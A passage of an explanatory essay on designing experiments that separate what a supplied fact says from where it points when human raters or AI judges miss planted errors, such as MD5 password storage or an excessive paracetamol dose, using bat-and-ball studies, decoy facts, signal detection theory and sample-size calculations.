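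Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick studied this mistake in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023). Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes the paper as a collection of 59 studies with more than 73,000 participants. In one experiment, they told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. Others first solved the puzzle with a total of $110, and most of them got the same two prices. According to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, three quarters of this group then maintained that $100 and $10 differ by $100.

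These people can clearly subtract 10 from 100, but an experimenter who used the subtraction as a knowledge test would have recorded a gap in most of them. With a less obvious fact, such as MD5 being unsafe, the experimenter would have no reason to doubt the result. A reviewer who has just approved the code might defend MD5 in the test only to avoid admitting the mistake.

People who got the two prices from someone else had no trouble with the check, so the difficulty seems to lie in checking one's own conclusion. This is another reason to supply the missing fact before the evaluator reaches a verdict, or to use separate groups.

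### The careless and the hopeless

Meyer and Frederick also gave people increasingly strong hints, which *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2023) describes in detail. The figures below come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What participants got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 13% |
| A warning to be careful because many people miss the problem | 23% |
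| A request to consider whether the answer could be $5 | 31% |
| The answer, with an instruction to enter it | 77% |

(The last two versions used $110 in place of $1.10.)

In eight other experiments, with 7,766 participants, the hint was "10 cents is not the answer". In three of these, participants answered before and after the hint, and the share of correct answers rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. In comparisons between separate groups, the share was 17 to 23 points higher with the hint.

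The hint rules out one answer but doesn't show how to find the right one. People who then got it right had therefore been able to solve the puzzle all along, and Meyer and Frederick call them "careless". They call those who still failed "hopeless", meaning unable or unwilling to work out the answer even after learning that their first one was wrong. In some of the experiments, most participants still failed after the hint.

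It is hard to say what fact the second group was missing. Anyone can check 10 cents by adding and subtracting two round numbers, and the hint had told them the check would fail. Some may not have known how to set up the calculation, which would be a gap in skill. Confidence may also have played a part. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* reports that most people who answered $10 were completely sure of it.

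A lack of knowledge is an even less plausible explanation for the 23% who failed when told what to enter. They only had to type the number 5, yet 18% of participants entered 10. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* suggests a version that pays for correct answers, since some participants may have been joking, but says that joking probably doesn't explain the result. Others may have recognised a familiar kind of puzzle and stopped reading before the instruction. Whatever the reason, another fact could not have helped them, because the instruction already gave them the answer.

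Experiments with supplied facts probably include some people who don't respond to any help, particularly online. When these people still miss the error after being given the fact, an experimenter may take it as evidence that they already had the fact, or that they needed a different one. Telling another group of participants exactly what the error is, and asking them to report it, would show how many people respond to any help at all. If 77% of those who missed the MD5 error report it when told to, and 50% report it after reading only that MD5 is unsafe, then the fact was enough for 0.50 / 0.77, or about 65%, of the people who respond to any help.

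For some misses, changing the work helps more than explaining it. Meyer and Frederick raised the success rate from 14% to 57% by making the difference between the two prices smaller, so that the easy subtraction no longer gave a plausible answer. In another puzzle, 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, and people have to say what share of everyone smokes. Only 7% got it right. When the question said "3 in 30 men", 49% did, although 3 in 30 is the same as 1 in 10. (With equal numbers of men and women, 4 in 60 people smoke, or 1 in 15.)

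Similarly, if the chatbot had to state every dose as a daily total, claim fourteen would give the dose as 8 grams a day, and a rater who knows that the limit for paracetamol is 4 grams a day would only have to compare the two numbers.

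## How to separate what a fact says from where it points

An experimenter who supplies only the sentence about MD5 can't tell whether it helped reviewers through its content or by directing them to the right line. To find out, the experimenter needs one group that gets the content without being directed to the line, and another that is only shown the line. Tyen and colleagues gave AI models the location of an error and no facts, while Srivatsa and colleagues gave models a correct solution that didn't mark the error. Running both conditions in one experiment shows how much the content and the location each contribute.

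### Four groups that missed the same error

For the password function and the fever answer, the experiment could go as follows:

1. The experimenter tells all evaluators that some of the work in the study contains an error and some doesn't.
2. The evaluators review the work and say whether it contains an error, where it is and why it is wrong.
3. The experimenter sets aside everyone who found the error and randomly assigns the rest to four groups.
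4. All four groups go through the whole work again, each with a different kind of help, and give a new verdict.

The announcement in step 1 gives everyone the same mild warning. Without it, a highlighted line would also reveal that something might be wrong, and the experimenter would mistake the effect of that warning for an effect of pointing.

| Group | Help with the password function | Help with the fever answer | Recovery |
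|---|---|---|---|
| Second look | A request to review the code again | A request to rate the answer again | 10% |
| Pointer only | A highlight on the line with MD5 | A highlight on claim fourteen | 40% |
| Fact among decoys | The sentence about MD5, plus a true fact about every other step | The limit for paracetamol, plus a true fact about each of the other nineteen claims | 25% |
| Fact alone | The sentence about MD5 | The limit for paracetamol | 60% |

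(The recovery rates are invented, and the same for both examples to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The decoys have to look as relevant as the sentence about MD5. One decoy could be that parameterised queries stop user input from running as a database command, which is true and is about a line of code that already uses them.

### How much each part contributes

Ten percent of evaluators recover with nothing more than a second look, so missing knowledge does not explain the whole 60% drop in misses in the last group. An experimenter who ran only that group would naturally credit all 60 points to missing knowledge.

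The content of the fact is worth 15 points without a pointer (25 − 10) and 20 points with one (60 − 40). Pointing is worth 30 points without the fact (40 − 10) and 35 with it (60 − 25). Together they add 50 points to the second look, which is 5 more than 15 + 30, so 5 points need both:

60 − 40 − 25 + 10 = 5

This is the usual measure of interaction on an additive scale, according to *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), a guide for medical researchers.

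If the help never causes a miss, the 5 points are the share of evaluators who need both the fact and the pointer minus the share who would recover with either one alone. With these recovery rates, anywhere from 5 to 20 evaluators in 100 could need both.

The number of evaluators who needed the fact is more certain. Out of 100 evaluators, 60 recover with the fact alone and 40 with the highlight, so 20 recover only because of the fact's content. That is a third of the 60 in the naive count. Even these 20 may not all have had a knowledge gap, since a fact can also remind evaluators of something they already knew or supply a reasoning step they missed.

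The sign of the interaction means little by itself because it depends on the scale. The fact raises recovery from 10% to 25% without a pointer and from 40% to 60% with one. It therefore helps slightly more with a pointer in percentage points (20 versus 15), but less as a ratio (1.5 versus 2.5). *A Tutorial on Interaction* has a real example of such a reversal, in which smoking and asbestos together raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects but by less than the product. Percentage points are the better scale for choosing a remedy because they show how many errors it would prevent.

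Kumar and colleagues used the same kind of design on an AI judge, varying four inputs. Showing the judge the source accounted for the entire gain of 32 percentage points in errors found. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, and showing the question improved neither measure. If they had supplied all four inputs at once, they could not have known that the question was unnecessary.

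### Decoys that bury the fact

The 25% in the decoy group is meaningful only if the decoys remove the pointing without causing raters to miss the fact. A rater who stops reading after the eighth of twenty facts may never reach the paracetamol limit. That rater's failure would make the content look less useful than it is, and the pointing look more useful than it is.

Forensic science has a similar problem with *fillers*, which are fingerprints from people known to be innocent. The examiner gets them along with the suspect's print, without knowing which is which. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested this on 347 students after a short training video. With only the suspect's print to compare, the students wrongly matched it to the crime-scene print in 35.7% of the cases where the two came from different people.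 Adding three fillers cut this to 13.2%, but correct matches also fell, from 67.7% to 38.5%, because students often picked a filler instead. Decoy facts are less likely to mislead, since believing one isn't a mistake, but they compete for attention in the same way.

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the influence of relevant ones on people's judgments, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) attributes it partly to people's assumption, normal in conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. In its experiment on judging a product, the effect did not appear when participants had been given reason to doubt that assumption. Experimenters should therefore tell evaluators that many of the facts concern correct passages. Pressure to justify a verdict may not help. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that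 irrelevant information had more influence on people who were accountable for their predictions.

Ten irrelevant documents barely affected Kumar's AI judge, but other models do get distracted. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a check for this. When a model with web search answers a question wrongly, the researchers rerun it with only the pages that contain the answer. If it now answers correctly, they run it again with those pages added to its original search results, and they count a failure at this stage as distraction.

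That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to missed errors. A rater who succeeds with the lone fact but fails with the full list may have overlooked the fact, or may have lost the hint about where to look. To tell these apart, the experimenter can add a fifth group that gets the full list and a highlight on claim fourteen. The highlight restores the hint, so if recovery stays well below 60%, the decoys are probably hurting the raters' performance.

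This check is too lenient in one respect, because highlighting the paracetamol dose also makes the paracetamol entry on the list easier to find. It helps to ask everyone in the decoy group, after the final verdict, what maximum dose the list gave. If a fifth of them never noticed it and recovered at 10%, the rate for a second look, the others must have recovered at about 29%, because 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.25. The content would then add about 19 points instead of 15, and the interaction would shrink from 5 points to about 1.

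### A pointer as strong as the fact

The comparison between 60% and 40% doesn't depend on decoys, but it assumes that the highlight points to the claim about as strongly as the lone fact does. The highlight may point more strongly, because a yellow line is hard to ignore and a rater may not connect the limit for paracetamol with claim fourteen. In that case, the comparison underestimates the value of the fact's content.

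A closer match is a true fact that points to the same passage without revealing the error. For example, the code reviewer could read that MD5 produces 128 bits, and the rater could read that Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen. Such facts may also remind some evaluators of what they know about the subject, so comparing against this control removes part of the effect of reminding as well as the effect of pointing. But such an odd sentence may make people wonder what the experimenter is after.

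Highlighting the wrong passage shows whether the location matters. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025), a study of AI models that repair insecure code, moved the marked line 2, 4 or 8 lines above or below the right one. In the fever example, the highlight could go on claim eleven instead of claim fourteen. If recovery still rises from 10% to 15%, 5 of the 30 points gained by highlighting claim fourteen may have come from more careful rereading. If recovery falls, the highlight is drawing people away from the error.

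A pointer can also mark a whole function instead of a single line. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives models the vulnerable function to repair in one test and has them find it themselves in another. For a long program, naming the function may come closer than highlighting a line to the hint that a lone fact gives.

### Clean twins and the readiness to object

For every group that reviews the flawed work, another group should review the clean twin. Evaluators who pass the twin the first time get the same four kinds of help, and the experimenter counts how many then object to the bcrypt line or the corrected dose. No evaluator should see both versions, because the difference between them would reveal the error.

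*Signal detection theory* provides a way to combine hits and false alarms. It assumes that each piece of work arouses some amount of suspicion, more on average when there is an error, and that an evaluator objects when the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Evaluators can find more errors by becoming better at telling flawed work from correct work, or just by lowering their threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how far apart flawed and correct work are in average suspicion, in standard deviations:

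*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The threshold has its own measure, *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2, which is higher for evaluators more reluctant to object.

Suppose one group reviews the password function without the fact, and another has the fact from the start. The hit rate rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but the false-alarm rate on the twin also rises, from 0.10 to 0.25. Then

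without the fact: *d*′ = −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03

with the fact: *d*′ = 0.25 − (−0.67) ≈ 0.93

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fact | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| With the fact | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| With the fact, if false alarms had not risen | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The reviewers with the fact object more readily, but they are no better at telling the error from correct work. The theory predicts that the group without the fact would have found 64% of the errors if it had just lowered its threshold until it objected to a quarter of the twins.

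Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would have given the opposite impression, because the difference rises from 30 points to 35. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that this difference still mixes sensitivity with readiness to object. In their example, quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they have become more reluctant to reject items. Remedies for that reluctance would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

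The fillers in the fingerprint experiment had the opposite effect on the threshold. Correct matches fell by 29 points, but *d*′ was about 0.8 with or without them. This calculation is rough because choosing among four prints isn't a yes-or-no task, but it agrees with the researchers' finding that the two methods did not differ significantly in how well suspect matches separated guilty from innocent.

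The drop from 1.03 to 0.93 is too small to show that the fact did harm. With 100 reviewers for each version of the code in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28. The measure also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and correct work. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. Yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to test that assumption, but researchers can test it with little extra effort by asking evaluators to rate their suspicion from 1 to 6.

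Whether a lower threshold helps depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 functions store passwords unsafely. The reviewers given the fact would catch 30 of these instead of 20, but they would also object to about 238 of the 950 safe functions, up from 95.

With AI models, the same evaluator can review both versions, and the experimenter can count a success only if the model flags the flawed one and clears the other. *Mono* (2025) did this with real code from before and after a security fix. Supplying more surrounding context raised F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, by 3 to 15%. The share of pairs the models got right rose by only 1.5 to 7.2%, and the best model still got fewer than half right.

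### Testing what evaluators know beforehand

A knowledge test before the review can show whether the 20 evaluators who needed the fact learned it or remembered it, which the four groups can't show. If the fact filled a knowledge gap, its advantage over the highlight should come from people who failed the test. If the advantage is just as large among people who passed, the fact probably reminded them of what they knew or supplied reasoning they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

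The format of a test affects who counts as knowing the fact. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, people got 59% of questions right when they could choose from a list of answers and 33% when they had to recall the answer. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, randomly assigned 375 medical students to answer open questions before or after multiple-choice versions. In one course, students who started with the open questions typically got about 21% of the questions wrong at first but right once they saw the options. Some of that was luck, since they had answered about 48% of the open questions wrongly, and guessing among four options would have gained them about 12 percentage points.

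Recognition is probably the fairer test for an evaluator, because the reviewer sees the name MD5 on the screen and never has to recall it. An experimenter can reduce the effect of lucky guesses by asking about several related facts.

A more serious problem is that the test may teach people the fact or remind them of it. In the other course, students scored 57% on open questions when they answered these first and 72% when they had already seen the multiple-choice versions. To limit this effect, the experimenter can give the test a week earlier, mixed with questions on other subjects, and to only half of the evaluators. If the tested half misses fewer errors in the first review, the test has served as a reminder.

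### Facts chosen by someone who has not seen the error

The experimenter knows that claim fourteen is wrong, and this can influence how they choose and word every fact on the list. A safer method is to give a pharmacist the clean twin and ask for one useful fact about each claim. The pharmacist can't favour claim fourteen because it is still correct in that version.

However, the pharmacist may write that paracetamol takes about an hour to work, which is true but doesn't expose the error. Asking for three facts per claim makes this less likely, but the important fact will be hard to find in a list of sixty. The experimenter could also discard the errors that the facts don't cover. This would leave errors whose relevant facts come easily to an expert, and these may also be the facts that evaluators are most likely to know.

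### New work that needs the same fact

A supplied fact can only point to a passage in the work that comes with it. After the second review, evaluators can therefore check a new piece of work that depends on the same fact, without help. The rater might get an answer about toothache that recommends 1.5 grams of paracetamol every four hours, which adds up to 9 grams a day. The reviewer might get a different program that also stores passwords with MD5. Nothing in the new work marks the relevant passage, as was the case for the residents who studied diseases a week before diagnosing them.

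The raters who got only the highlight are a good comparison group because they also spent time on claim fourteen and may also be suspicious of doses, but the experimenter never told them the limit. If 50% of the raters who got the fact find the error in the toothache answer, compared with 35% of those who got only the highlight, the 15-point difference is probably due to the fact's content.

This control needs another work with a planted error, another clean twin and more of the evaluators' time. People may also forget the fact or not notice that it applies, so a poor result wouldn't show that the fact was useless in the first review. Placing the toothache answer among several unrelated ones makes it less obvious that the study is about paracetamol, but takes even longer.

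### Asking for an explanation

An evaluator may object to a highlighted line without knowing what is wrong with it. An experimenter who doesn't ask for an explanation would therefore overestimate recovery in the highlight group and underestimate how much the content of the fact adds.

Explanations can also favour the group with the fact, because its members can copy the sentence they have just read. The experimenter can do better by asking for something the fact doesn't contain. For example, the rater could work out how much paracetamol someone would take in a day by following the answer, and the reviewer could describe what a thief could do with a copy of the database. These questions prompt evaluators to reason further, so the experimenter should ask them after the verdict and shouldn't let anyone revise it afterwards.

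Someone then has to grade the explanations without knowing which group they came from. *From SFT to RL* (2026) gives an example of strict grading on a clean twin. An AI grader reads another model's analysis of code in which programmers have already fixed a vulnerability. It marks the analysis incorrect only if the analysis reports a flaw with exactly the same root cause. A different flaw counts as "unknown", even one of the same general type, since real code may well contain other flaws. The instructions also warn the grader not to conclude from the description of the old flaw that it is still there, which suggests that a supplied fact can also mislead graders who know the error.

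### Before or after the verdict

The four-group experiment supplies help after a first verdict because the experimenter needs to know who missed the error. By then, some evaluators may defend their verdict or have stopped searching, as the radiologists who got a patient's history late may have. To test for this, another group can get the fact from the start. Suppose 40% of evaluators find the error unaided and the fact restores detection in 60% of the rest. If timing makes no difference, 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76% of the new group should find the error. For a fair comparison, its members should also read the work twice. A figure well above 76% would suggest that giving a first verdict kept some evaluators from finding the error.

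Forensic practice gives a reason to supply the fact later. In *linear sequential unmasking*, examiners study the evidence from the crime scene before they see anything about the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* explains that even relevant information can bias an examiner, who may reason backwards from the suspect's sample to the evidence. In the handwriting example in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the expert examines the questioned document before seeing the suspect's writing. A rater who knows the paracetamol limit from the start can likewise search the answer for something that violates it. Supplying the fact later preserves a first verdict that the fact did not influence. To also see what the fact would do in a normal briefing, another group has to receive it at the start.

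### How many misses the experiment needs

The standard formula for the size of each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between recovery rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. Telling 40% from 60% takes about 97 misses per group, and telling 10% from 25% takes about 100. Four groups of 97 make 388 misses. If 40% of reviewers find the error straight away, the experimenter has to recruit about 650 people to get them. Equally large groups for the clean twin add about 430 more, assuming that 10% object to it in the first review. The two code review experiments with planted flaws had about 150 participants each.

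Estimating the interaction takes a much larger experiment than estimating an average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the rule in its title. An interaction estimate has twice the standard error of an average effect estimate, and the rule assumes the interaction is half as large as the average effect, so the sample has to be 4² = 16 times as big. The factor drops to 4 if the interaction is as large as the average effect, and to 1 if it is twice as large, which would happen if the fact were useless to anyone who didn't know where to look.

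In the invented results, the fact adds 17.5 points on average and the interaction is 5 points, so the factor is (2 × 17.5 / 5)², or 49. Detecting the interaction with 80% power would take about 2,400 misses per group and nearly 16,000 reviewers. With 97 misses per group, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from −12 to 22. An estimate would have to exceed 17 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be more than three times the true size.

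This is easier with AI judges, because an experimenter can put the same miss through all four conditions and compare the results directly. With human judges, the experimenter should probably not try to estimate the interaction. If only about 200 misses are available, it may be best to split them into two groups, one shown with the highlight alone and the other with the highlight and the fact. Judges in both groups know where to look, so the difference between the groups measures what the fact's content adds, and no decoys are needed.
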